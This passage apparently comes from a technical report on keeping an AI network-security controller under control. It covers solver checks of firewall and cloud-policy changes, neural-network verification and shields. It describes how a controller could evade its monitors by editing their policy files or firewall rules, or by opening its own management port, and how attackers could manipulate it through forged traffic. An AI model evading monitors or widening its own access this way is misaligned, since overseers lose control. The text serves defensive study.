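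Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them to. But controllers can break security without an attacker, as the deny rule in the running example showed. SEAGENT would stop such a mistake only if the mistake happened to match a forbidden path.

Agenra's trusted base includes the Python code that connects the proven core to the tools. The tools must do only what the application has declared. The barrier that stops the agent from changing the policy is within a single Python process and can't contain arbitrary Python code, so an agent that could run its own code there might get around it. The proofs also assume that the monitor handles one call at a time, so they don't cover several controllers acting at once.

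Conflux depends most on its record of who influenced what. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give an example in which this record fails. An attacker controls a gateway that delivers genuine messages from trusted people but withholds conflicting ones. The record names only the people who wrote the delivered messages, although the attacker influenced the agent by choosing which messages it received. On the example network, an attacker who could suppress selected alerts would have the same power.

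All three monitors also rely on the files that hold their own policies, labels or permissions. If the controller's credentials give it access to those files, it can repeat the three steps, this time by editing the monitor's policy. The example company should keep the files on a machine that the controller can't log in to. It should also prevent the controller from changing the firewall rules that protect that machine, since the controller could otherwise open a path to it without changing any permissions.

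## Checking a proposed change with a solver

A reference monitor can confirm that the controller has permission to edit the firewall, but a permitted edit can still open the database to guests. To catch that before the edit goes live, a program has to determine which of all possible packets the new rules would let through. It can't test them one at a time, because two 32-bit addresses and a 16-bit port alone allow 2⁸⁰ combinations. *Checking Firewall Equivalence with Z3* (2018), which describes work on Microsoft's Azure cloud, calculates that testing that many would take 38 million years at a billion packets a second.

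A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver avoids the problem. It takes a logical formula over numbers, addresses or strings, and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research, compared two of Azure's firewalls in a fraction of a second.

### From a rule list to a formula

To a solver, an address is a 32-bit number, and a range such as 10.9.0.0/16 is a test on the number's first 16 bits. Each firewall rule then becomes a formula rᵢ(x), which is true if packet x matches rule i. In *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (2014), Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues combine these formulas from the bottom of the list upwards. Below the last rule the firewall refuses everything, so the starting formula is "false". Each rule above it adds one step:

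Pᵢ(x) = rᵢ(x) ∨ Pᵢ₊₁(x) if rule i allows

Pᵢ(x) = ¬rᵢ(x) ∧ Pᵢ₊₁(x) if rule i denies

The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". If a rule is an allow rule, a packet gets through when the rule matches it or the rules below would allow it. If it is a deny rule, a packet gets through only when the rule doesn't match it and the rules below would allow it. P₁ describes the whole firewall, and its length grows only in proportion to the number of rules.

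Cloud access policies usually ignore the order of their rules. A request succeeds if at least one allow rule matches and no deny rule does:

(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

The variables are then mostly strings: who is asking, what they want to do, and to which file or service.

### The database alarm

Suppose the example company's web server has the address 10.2.0.5, and its database has the address 10.3.0.5 and listens on port 5432. The firewall has two rules:

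1. Allow anyone to reach the web server on port 443.
2. Allow the web server to reach the database on port 5432.

Someone installs a reporting program on a staff machine, 10.1.3.8, and the program tries to query the database every minute. The firewall refuses each attempt, which sets off a failed-connection alarm. To stop the alarm, the controller proposes a rule that allows every address beginning with 10 (10.0.0.0/8) to reach the database on port 5432.

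With s for the source address, d for the destination and p for the port, the old and new policies are

Old = (d = 10.2.0.5 ∧ p = 443) ∨ (s = 10.2.0.5 ∧ d = 10.3.0.5 ∧ p = 5432)

New = (s ∈ 10.0.0.0/8 ∧ d = 10.3.0.5 ∧ p = 5432) ∨ Old

Invariant A says that no guest or internet address can reach the database. If every address outside 10.0.0.0/8 counts as the internet, the packets that A forbids are

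Bad = d = 10.3.0.5 ∧ (s ∈ 10.9.0.0/16 ∨ s ∉ 10.0.0.0/8)

The solver searches for a packet that satisfies New ∧ Bad. It might return s = 10.9.0.1, d = 10.3.0.5, p = 5432, which is a guest connecting to the database. Any of the 65,536 guest addresses could be the source in a counterexample.

The controller then narrows its rule to the staff network, 10.1.0.0/16, and the solver reports that the query has no solution. A packet to the database can't match the web rule, so it is allowed only if it comes from 10.1.0.0/16 or from the web server. Both are inside 10.0.0.0/8 and outside 10.9.0.0/16, so neither source satisfies Bad. This reasoning applies to all 2⁸⁰ packets without testing any of them.

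### Invariants, equivalence and exact differences

A solver can also compare the new policy with the old one. They are equivalent if no packet satisfies

(New ∧ ¬Old) ∨ (Old ∧ ¬New)

This is the right check for a cleanup that should not change what the rules allow. The Azure engineers used it when they replaced an overlapping mix of allow and block lists with a simple allow list. A mistake would have exposed machines or cut them off.

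An equivalence check covers only the current rules, so it can't account for later edits. It would have passed the earlier deletion of the guest deny rule, because the hole opened only when a technician added a temporary rule. The company therefore has to check both people's edits and the controller's against Invariant A.

When a change is meant to do something, the useful result is the exact difference: New ∧ ¬Old for what the change newly allows, and Old ∧ ¬New for what it newly refuses. One example packet tells an administrator little about either. SecGuru, the tool that Jayaraman and colleagues built, therefore starts from one packet in the difference and widens each field as far as it can while every packet in the block still belongs. It records the block, excludes it and looks for another packet, until none is left. For the controller's original rule, the newly allowed traffic is a single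 block:

- source 10.0.0.0 to 10.2.0.4, or 10.2.0.6 to 10.255.255.255
- destination 10.3.0.5
- port 5432

The gap in the source range is the web server, which already had access.

The difference can also reveal a problem with the repaired rule. That rule satisfies Invariant A, but it opens the database to all 65,536 staff addresses when only one machine requested access. A rule that allows only 10.1.3.8 would also stop the alarm. The database's owner should decide whether the reporting program gets access at all.

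Relational verification extends this idea to whole networks. Xu, Yuan and colleagues presented a tool for this, Rela, in 2024. An engineer specifies which traffic should change and how, and requires everything else to stay the same. Rela then compares the network's paths before and after the change, using automata (simple machines that recognise sequences) instead of an SMT solver. On changes to a global backbone with over a thousand routers, 93% of the specifications needed fewer than ten terms, and Rela checked 80% of the changes within 20 minutes. That is fast enough for planned maintenance but too slow for a controller that has to stop an attack.

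### Solvers in production

*Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) reports that Microsoft has used SecGuru since 2013. SecGuru checks changes before they go live and keeps checking the rules on running devices. On Azure's own rule lists, Jayaraman and colleagues measured an average of 0.3 seconds to check a property and 3 seconds to list a difference in its most compact form. The worst case took 59 minutes, for two unrelated lists of 15,000 rules each, but a controller's edit normally leaves most of the list unchanged. A related tool checks the forwarding tables in all of Microsoft's data centres and sends Z3 more than 5 billion queries a day, according to the company's *network verification* page.

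Amazon's Zelkova performs similar checks on access permissions in its cloud, AWS. It determines whether one policy allows anything that another does not, so a customer can write a limit as an ordinary policy and check a proposed policy against it. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues reported in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* that Zelkova ran from a few million to tens of millions of times a day and solved 99% of a million sampled queries within 160 milliseconds.

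One of the paper's examples shows why a text search isn't enough. A policy lets anyone send messages to a queue, though it appears to allow only one named source, because its condition is also met when a request names no source.

Zelkova returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it can't handle. Wildcards in strings make the general problem very hard, so some "unknown" results are unavoidable. A company that uses a solver to approve a controller's changes should treat "unknown" as a refusal, because otherwise policies the solver couldn't check will go live.

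Zelkova checks one policy at a time, but AWS often combines several to decide a request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two accounts. The policy on a photo store in one account grants access to the other account as a whole, and that account passes the access on to a role called Ace. AWS lets Ace read the photos, although the store's policy, checked alone, doesn't allow it. Combining separate yes-or-no results can't reproduce this decision, because the model has to follow the delegation from account to role.

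Their successor tool does follow it. It handles about two million requests a week and answers 99% of them within 349 milliseconds. One team at Amazon uses it to check that proposed changes to organisation-wide policies neither permit forbidden access nor block access that applications need. These are the same kinds of requirement as Invariants A and B.

Amazon also designed a policy language, Cedar, to support this sort of analysis. AWS products use it at scale, and it is open source, according to *Cedar* (2024). Its developers modeled the language in Lean, the proof checker behind Agenra's certificates, and proved basic properties, including that a matching "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. They also run the model and the production code on random inputs and compare the results. The proofs apply to the model, so confidence in the production code still depends partly on testing.

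On a network with many routers, a solver also needs the routes that traffic will take. Batfish computes these from the configuration files of all the devices, and can then check, for example, whether traffic can get from one machine to another or whether a firewall rule ever takes effect. It has been open source since 2014, and several Fortune 500 companies were using it in production by 2019, according to a talk that year by Halperin (2019). Some verifiers cover every set of routes that the configurations could produce, but Gupta (2022) reported that the largest demonstrations involved 2,000 to 3,000 routers. Operators at Alibaba use Jinjing to verify planned updates to firewall rules. *Safely and Automatically Updating In-Network ACL Configurations with Intent Language* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that Jinjing has prevented significant downtime.

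*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk by engineers who built a simplified version of Zelkova, argued that access policies probably don't need Zelkova's formal guarantees. That may well be right for a person who writes a few short policies, but it is less convincing for a controller that makes hundreds of changes a day, especially when a check takes less than a second.

### Language models with a solver in the loop

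Language models are still poor at writing access policies unaided. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave two leading models 375 sets of requirements and one attempt at each. More than 97% of the policies were valid Cedar, but only 33.6% of GPT-6 Astra's and 30.7% of Claude Opus 5's allowed and refused all the requests they should.

A typical mistake is an exception that overrides too much. Suppose a company lets its finance managers make payments only during office hours and only for approved invoices, but waives the approval when the manager is on the corporate network. A model may write this exception as a separate rule that omits the office-hours limit. The policy looks sensible, but it lets a manager on that network make payments at midnight. A solver would quickly find such a request.

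*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses such counterexamples in a loop to correct policies that a model writes. Before the model writes a policy, the system sets a target that the model can't change during the loop. The target consists of "ceilings", which limit what the policy may allow, and "floors", which list what it must allow. Invariant A is a ceiling, and B is a floor. The solver checks each draft against the target. If the draft fails, the model gets back the failed check, a counterexample if there is one, and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy.

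They tested how much the feedback helps on 100 tasks with ready-made targets, using GPT-5.5 at a low effort setting:

| What the model received | Tasks solved | Failed checks left per task |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements only, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 |
| Requirements and target, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
| The solver's raw feedback, repeated attempts | 94 | 0.10 |
| Feedback with the direction of repair | 100 | 0.00 |

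The complete system solved all 221 tasks, both with GPT-5.5 and with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It averaged fewer than three attempts and less than five cents per task, and took between 9 and 25 seconds. That delay would be acceptable for most changes, though perhaps not while an intruder is moving between machines.

Zhou and colleagues tried using the solver in training instead, so that the finished model would need no feedback. They first trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on verified policies, which raised its success rate from 2.7% to 42.9%. Further training on failed checks and counterexamples raised it to 46.9%. The model then beat both leading models but was still wrong more than half the time, so its policies would need checking before use.

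The evidence is thinner for network settings. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025), a language model wrote router configurations and revised them using the errors a syntax checker returned. A third of the outputs were valid at first, and the model corrected 87.5% of the errors within five rounds. The remaining errors included missing deny rules, which a syntax checker can't detect because a rule list is still valid without them. *Reparo* (2026) found a similar limit for access policies generated from 228 software repositories. Repair made nearly all the policies valid, but their decisions agreed less often with an independent reference as the number of conditions in a decision grew.

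### Specifications written by the same model

The 221 solved tasks came with prepared targets. A company usually has only a document in plain English, so a language model may have to write the target too. Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 200 cases for which they had a reference policy, using GPT-6 Luna with and without AutoCedar. The model wrote a policy equivalent to the reference in 132 cases on its own and in 178 with AutoCedar.

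AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 policies, and the solver certified all 197 against their targets. Nineteen of these, about one in ten, were still wrong because their targets were wrong. Seventeen of the 19 allowed too much, because a floor in the target required the policy to allow something that the reference refuses. In those 17 cases, the solver would have rejected the correct policy.

Some misreadings cannot be detected by any later check. One of AutoCedar's examples is a music site where band members may download their own band's album. If the target records only that someone has the role "band member", a member of any band can download the album. The policy then contains the same mistake as the target, so comparing the two does not reveal it.

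AutoCedar can ask a person to approve each small piece of the target, which might catch such mistakes. Its designers have not yet measured how well people do this. For a controller, it is safer for people to write the few most important invariants and keep them where the controller can't edit them. A model could still propose others.

### Missing invariants

Even correct invariants may leave something out. Suppose the controller proposes to open its management port to every address in 10.0.0.0/8, perhaps to end another alarm. The database stays closed to guests, customers can still reach the web server, and administrators can still stop the controller. Invariants A, B and C all hold, so the solver approves the change. Any guest can then try to log in to the controller, because invariant C requires access for administrators but doesn't forbid it for anyone else.

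The exact difference would expose this, because it lists guest traffic to the management port as newly allowed. Somebody then has to read the difference, or the company can limit automatic approval to small differences of a kind it has agreed to in advance.

Azure faced the same problem with an old list of more than 3,000 rules that nobody fully understood. Engineers wrote properties for the traffic they did understand and left the rest unspecified. They checked each edit against those properties and added new ones as they learned more. Over time they cut the list to under 1,000 rules without a major outage.

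An AWS service helps customers who don't yet have properties to check. It works out who has access to what and asks the customer which of these findings are intended, as *Access Control Verification for Everyone* explains. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues) describes how the service condenses a complicated policy into a short list of statements about who has access to what. Reviewing this list is easier than writing logic, although a customer in a hurry may approve everything on it.

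Another approach derives properties from a network that already works. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) judges repairs by language models using Batfish and properties mined from a reference network. The drawback for a security controller is that mined properties preserve whatever the network did before, including access nobody meant to grant.

Even a word like "public" needs a definition. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* that one of Zelkova's conditions for calling a policy public is that it allows access from more than a set number of addresses. A policy just under that threshold isn't public by this definition, but it could still let in an attacker.

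### Errors in the model of the network

A solver's proof is about formulas, which may describe the network wrongly. The encoding above leaves out the flags that mark whether a packet opens a connection or belongs to an existing one. Many routers have a rule that admits any packet flagged as part of an existing connection, without checking that the connection exists. SecGuru includes the flags. In one comparison, it reported that adding this rule let in all valid TCP packets from anywhere, except those that open a connection. A model with only addresses and ports can't express that result.

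Tests can find some of these errors. Barnett and colleagues compared their model with AWS's real authorization code on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and the two agreed every time. AWS's documentation differed in two unusual cases, and the company corrected it. The tests covered how policies combine, but not whether Zelkova models each single policy correctly.

Tantsura (2022) describes a way to rely less on a hand-written model of router software. The system applies a proposed change to an emulated copy of the network, where running software produces the routes. The Z3 solver then checks the copy for every possible packet. The result may not hold for the real network if the copy differs from it.

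Formulas also go out of date. If the company's guest Wi-Fi runs out of addresses and someone adds 10.10.0.0/16, the formula for Invariant A still treats only 10.9.0.0/16 as guests. A rule that lets the new guests reach the database would pass. Azure deals with changing addresses by generating its properties from templates and current data about each site. The example company could instead name the machines that may reach the database and forbid all others:

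Bad = d = 10.3.0.5 ∧ s ∉ 10.1.0.0/16 ∧ s ≠ 10.2.0.5

With this version, a forgotten update is more likely to block a legitimate machine than to admit a guest, and the owner of a blocked machine will usually complain.

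## Proving properties of the learned policy itself

A solver that checks firewall changes can't do anything until the controller proposes one. Researchers can also examine a trained policy in advance and try to prove that it will never make certain decisions. The proof usually has this form:

for every input x in a region X, the network's output N(x) stays within stated bounds.

Such a proof covers every input in X, even if there are infinitely many, but only for a network with exactly these weights.

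### A small worked case

Suppose the example company exchanges orders with a trusted partner, and a very small neural network decides whether to block an outside address. It reads an alert level a, between 0 and 1, and a flag t, which is 1 for the partner's address and 0 for any other. It computes a block score,

ReLU(2a − t) − 0.5

and the controller blocks the address if the score is above zero. ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Many neural networks consist mainly of weighted sums and ReLUs.

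The company wants to prove that the controller never blocks the partner while the alert level is at most 0.2. With t = 1, the value of 2a − t lies between −1 and −0.6. ReLU maps every value in that range to zero, so the score is always −0.5 and the property holds.

The same calculation is inconclusive for alert levels up to 0.9. The value of 2a − 1 now lies between −1 and 0.8, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.8, and the score between −0.5 and 0.3. The positive upper bound alone doesn't prove a violation, because bounds can be wider than the range of values a network produces. In this case there is a violation, because when a is above 0.5 the score equals 2a − 1.5, which is positive once a exceeds 0.75. One counterexample is a = 0.8, which gives a score of 0.1.

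An attacker could exploit this by forging traffic from the partner's address until the alert level passes 0.75. The controller would then block the partner, much as the signature generators described earlier blocked legitimate customers. The proof for levels up to 0.2 would still be correct, because it doesn't cover whether the alert level is accurate.

### Why bounds can be too loose

The calculation above is called interval arithmetic. It takes the lowest and highest possible values through the network one step at a time, which is fast but ignores how the values depend on each other. Consider

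ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

Subtracting a number from itself always gives zero. But if the number can be anything from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 for the result. In a deep network, this kind of error can grow from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

A better method bounds each ReLU by straight lines:

x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

Subtracting one term from the other cancels x and leaves a difference between −0.5 and 0.5, a range half as wide as before but still not exact. Splitting the range of x at zero removes the remaining error, because the expression is x − x when x is positive and 0 − 0 when x is negative, and both equal zero.

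### Exact and bound-based methods

Exact methods rely on this kind of splitting. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once a solver has fixed which of these every neuron does, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check. A mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints over whole and real numbers, can represent a neuron with input u and output y by adding a switch z and a spare variable s:

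u = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

z = 1 ⇒ s = 0

z = 0 ⇒ y = 0

Given enough time, an exact method either proves the property or finds a counterexample. But n neurons can be on or off in up to 2ⁿ combinations. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Bound-based methods are much faster, but they return "unknown" when their bounds are too loose. The best current tools combine the two in a method called branch and bound. They compute bounds for the whole region, split it only where the bounds are inconclusive, and repeat. Many neurons behave the same way throughout a region, so the tools never need to split on them.

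Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either with a proof or with a counterexample. These are some of its results:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
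| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 of 150 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The tools have become much faster on the collision-avoidance problems. Some of these problems originally took days or never finished, but three tools now solve all of them with a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

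A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGGNet16 problems concern small changes to particular images, so each problem covers a tiny part of the network's possible inputs. The transformers have about a two-thousandth as many parameters, but their attention layers, which combine different parts of the input, are harder to bound than ReLUs.

The tools can be wrong. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN for one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but false proofs would be hard to catch because the problems' designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. Many tools also model the network using exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its calculations, so a result very close to a boundary may not hold when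 the network runs. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Learned network controllers

Researchers have applied these methods to controllers that choose video quality, set sending rates, schedule jobs and share out radio capacity. None of the three studies described here verified a controller that changes security settings. The competition's malware classifiers are closer in subject, but they only label files and don't change any settings.

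In an early study, *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (2021), Dethise, Canini and Narodytska examined Pensieve, a neural network with about 110,000 parameters that picks one of six quality levels for each piece of a streamed video. They encoded it for a mixed-integer solver and calculated how far an attacker would have to shift its inputs to change a decision. Shifting every input by 4.2% of its range was enough in a situation where the network was already uncertain, while a steadier situation required 8.1%. An attacker who could change only the amount of buffered video would need shifts of 14% and 33.5%, respectively.

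The same calculation could show a company which telemetry gives an attacker the most influence over its controller. However, it covers only situations close to a chosen one, so somebody has to choose situations that matter.

Dethise and colleagues also proved a broader property, that when the last four speed measurements were 1,200 kilobits per second, Pensieve never ranked the quality level with that bitrate highest, whatever its other inputs. Pensieve could still choose that level occasionally, because it picked at random according to the probabilities its network produced. For a proof to cover a controller's actual decisions, a company should either make the controller always take the top-ranked action or prove something about the probabilities.

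Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, removed the need to choose individual situations. They compared two copies of the same policy π, one with input x and the other with a slightly different input x + s, and let x range over a whole region:

for every x in X and every s with −ε ≤ sᵢ ≤ ε, |π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ d

A small change in the input must never change the action by more than d levels. The two top-ranked actions aren't known in advance, so the researchers listed every pair of actions that would break this rule and used a solver to check whether any input could produce each pair. For a radio controller with 30 levels of capacity, this took 210 checks. The property holds if no input can produce any of these pairs.

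One counterexample for that controller came from a lightly loaded network, where changing the inputs by at most a thousandth of their range raised the allocation from 3 units to 29. Ordinary measurement noise could change the inputs by that much. Tests on typical traffic would probably have missed this, since similar cases seem to have been rare in the training data.

The study used three solvers that represent the main approaches: Marabou (an SMT solver for neural networks), Gurobi (a mixed-integer solver) and α,β-CROWN. They often succeeded on different questions. For the larger of two Pensieve networks, about 60% of the settled questions could be answered within ten minutes by only one of the three solvers. A network with about a quarter as many parameters earned nearly the same reward and left about 45% fewer questions unanswered. A company that plans to verify its controller therefore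 has good reason to train a small one.

The outcome also depends heavily on the size of the input region. For Aurora, which adjusts how fast a computer sends data, all three solvers proved three properties when each input was limited to 70% of its range. Over the full range, only Gurobi reached an answer, and it found violations of all three properties. Aurora had nine inputs in this study, so the smaller region contained 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the possible combinations. The excluded values may be rare in normal use, but an attacker could try to produce them.

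Some properties held at one stage of training and failed later, so a company would have to verify the policy again after retraining. Zangooei and colleagues also dealt only with numerical actions and left unordered ones to future work. A security controller chooses between actions such as isolating a laptop and resetting a password, which have no natural order. People could still list by hand which combinations of actions are forbidden in almost identical cases, such as doing nothing in one and isolating the database in another.

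### From one decision to a whole run

A controller's decisions change what it observes next, so a harmful result may take several steps. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, handled this by unrolling, which means joining k copies of the network so that each copy's decision affects the next copy's input. Let I describe the starting states, T the possible steps from one state to the next, and B the bad states. The solver looks for states that satisfy

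I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

If there are no counterexamples within a given number of steps, the controller can't reach a bad state in that many steps. The designers must describe how the controller's environment responds to each action. To be safe, they can include more responses than can really occur. A proof then remains valid, but a counterexample may be something that could never happen.

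Unrolling a version of Aurora with just two copies of its neural network revealed a serious fault. Even when network conditions were excellent, the controller could keep lowering its sending rate until it reached the minimum, and then stay there.

Verification time rises quickly with the number of steps, because k copies of a network with n neurons have up to 2ᵏⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Another property requires that Aurora not keep up its sending rate forever while it loses many packets. Checking it took seconds for up to three steps and hours for seven or eight, and at nine the solver timed out after 24 hours. The researchers had replaced some of Aurora's functions with ReLUs and retrained it, so their results don't apply directly to the original controller.

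Unrolling can also stop just before a violation. In the worked case, suppose the partner's alert level starts at zero. Each minute it halves, and new events then add up to 0.4. At worst, the levels are

0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75, 0.775, …

The controller blocks the partner only above 0.75, so a check of the first four minutes passes, but the controller can block the partner in the fifth.

Induction can prove a property for runs of any length. Suppose new events add at most 0.3 a minute instead, and consider the condition a ≤ 0.7. It holds at the start. If it holds in one minute, a is at most 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65 in the next, so the condition still holds. The partner's score is negative whenever a ≤ 0.7, so the controller never blocks the partner.

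The difficult part is finding a condition that remains true after every step. Eliyahu and colleagues left this to future work for their controllers. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, taken from simulated control tasks with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN proved six and found counterexamples for the other six. A company network has far more variables. The proof also assumes the limit of 0.3, which an attacker who can generate more alerts would exceed.

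### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Another approach is to train a decision tree to imitate the network. A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as "Is this the partner's address?" and "Is the alert level above 0.9?", and each path through the tree ends in an action. A solver checks a property by examining every path, and a tree with 500 endings has only 500 paths. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama extracted trees from networks that played simple games and verified properties of the trees.

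A proof about a decision tree doesn't apply to the neural network it imitates. Zangooei and colleagues cite one system, Metis, whose trees matched the original network's decisions only 84% of the time. If a controller makes 200 decisions a day, a tree that accurate would differ from it on about 32 of them, and any of those 32 could break the property proved for the tree.

The company can avoid this gap by using the tree as the controller instead of the network. This may reduce performance, but the company can measure the loss before deciding. People can also read a small tree as they would a playbook, though a tree with thousands of branches is much harder to follow.

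### Why these methods don't reach large language models

Existing proofs for language models cover much less than a company would need. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined whether the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) from GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters, would stay the same under very small changes to the model's numerical input. At one size of change, the method certified 54% of samples with a smaller safety margin and 40% with a larger one. The researchers chose the larger margin partly because the smaller one had let some false certificates through. Tests found none with the larger margin, but choosing it this way makes the result weaker evidence than a strict proof.

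Size is one obstacle to proving properties of a learned policy. The 14-billion-parameter incident-response model described earlier is more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, and leading models are probably much larger. Attention layers are another obstacle, as results on the competition's small transformers showed.

The property is also hard to state. An attacker who writes to a log adds whole sentences rather than slightly changing its numbers, and no small region around one log contains all the sentences they might write. The model produces a command one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its next input, so verifying a 30-token command by unrolling would take 30 linked copies of the model. The solver would still need a definition of a harmful command, and whether a command is harmful often depends on the rest of the network's settings.

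A company that uses a language-model controller can still get useful proofs by checking the firewall rules the controller proposes, or by proving properties of a monitor or shield that restricts the controller's actions.

### How far proof can reach

Some researchers hope to extend this approach to AI systems that act in the world at large. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. They argue that tests alone are not enough for very capable systems, because an AI may behave differently in situations nobody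 tested.

For the example company, the world model would describe the firewall and the machines behind it, the specification would be Invariants A to C, and a solver could be the verifier.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and apply to the physical world only as far as the model of it is accurate. Many of the worst threats from AI involve biology or human behaviour, which nobody can model in enough detail. Even a good model would need precise data about the present state of the world, and people would have to keep inspecting physical systems to make sure the proof still applied. Dickson also doubted that AI would make such modelling much easier before the dangers arrived.

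Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that it doesn't promise certainty. Its guarantees are relative to a world model that can include uncertainty, and early uses could be in limited settings where good models are feasible. The approach also doesn't require proofs about a large network's inner workings, since a verifier can check the network's outputs instead.

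Dickson now looks too pessimistic about AI's ability to help with verification software. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was built in two months using Claude Code and received no penalties for wrong answers in the main track. But faster and cheaper verifiers don't make a world model more accurate, so Dickson's main objection still stands.

It is much less damaging for a firewall than for biology. People designed the firewall, its rules are available in full, and a model can predict very accurately which packets it will let through. Predicting what an attacker will do next, or which alerts a new program will cause, is much harder. A company can therefore reasonably seek a proof that no proposed rule opens the database to guests. It should put much less trust in a proof that its controller will never block a customer by mistake, because that depends on how customers and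 attackers behave.

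## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A change can satisfy every invariant when it goes live and still leave the network one step from a violation. In the earlier example, removing the guest deny rule was harmless until a technician added a temporary rule. To block that removal, a program has to work out what other people could do next. A shield does this by treating the network as a game between the controller and everyone else who can act on it. It works like a reference monitor, except that its rules come from solving the game.

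### Solving the game

The two players, a defender and an attacker, take turns. A position in the game records the relevant state of the network and whose turn it is. Some positions are unsafe because they violate an invariant. The following procedure finds every position from which the attacker can force a violation:

1. Start with the set of unsafe positions.
2. Add each attacker position that has at least one move into the set, because the attacker needs only one way in.
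3. Add each defender position whose every move leads into the set, because the defender has no way out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The final set is called the attractor. From any position outside it, the defender has at least one move that stays outside, and the attacker has no move that leads in. The shield allows the defender only moves that stay outside, so a game that starts outside the attractor never reaches an unsafe position.

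The deny rule gives a small example with eight positions. The deny rule and the temporary rule can each be present or absent, and it is either the controller's turn or the technician's. The controller can add or remove the deny rule, the technician can add or remove the temporary rule, and either can do nothing. The technician means no harm but takes the attacker's role because the shield has to account for anything the technician might do.

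The two positions with the temporary rule and no deny rule are unsafe. In the first round, the procedure adds the position in which neither rule is present and it is the technician's turn, because the technician could add the temporary rule. If it is the controller's turn, the controller can restore the deny rule, so that position is not added. The second round adds nothing, so the attractor has three positions. Removing the deny rule always leads to one of them, so the shield blocks the removal.

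### Shields for learning systems

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) took shields, which researchers had already built for conventional systems, and applied them to reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to two litres a second flow in while a valve is open, and once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the tank could fill before the valve is allowed to close.

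A shield can act before or after the controller chooses an action. Before the choice, it gives the controller a list of safe actions. After the choice, it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. This second method also works for a policy that is already trained and has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields block an action only if it could lead to a violation that the shield might be unable to prevent later.

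The shield usually has to stay on after training, because a policy trained with one may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) measured this in six small simulated worlds. Over 5,000 training episodes, agents without a shield broke the safety rule in 3,153 episodes on average, and shielded agents never did. Switching the shield off abruptly during training led to 1,867 violations, compared with 27 when it was phased out gradually.

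### A five-machine network

In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) applied the method to a simulated network with a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. Each machine is clean, compromised without the defender's knowledge, detected as compromised, isolated or destroyed. The attacker starts on the gateway and spreads along six one-way links, including a forgotten VPN connection from the gateway straight to the workstation.

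The defender has two requirements:

- The database and the backup must never both be compromised, detected or destroyed.
- At least three machines must be active, meaning neither isolated nor destroyed.

A separate specification limits the attacker to two attempts to destroy a machine. The procedure ignores any attacker move that would break this limit.

Five machines with five possible conditions give 3,125 combinations. Each position also records whose turn it is (two values), the status of the defender's requirements (six) and how much of the destruction limit the attacker has used (four):
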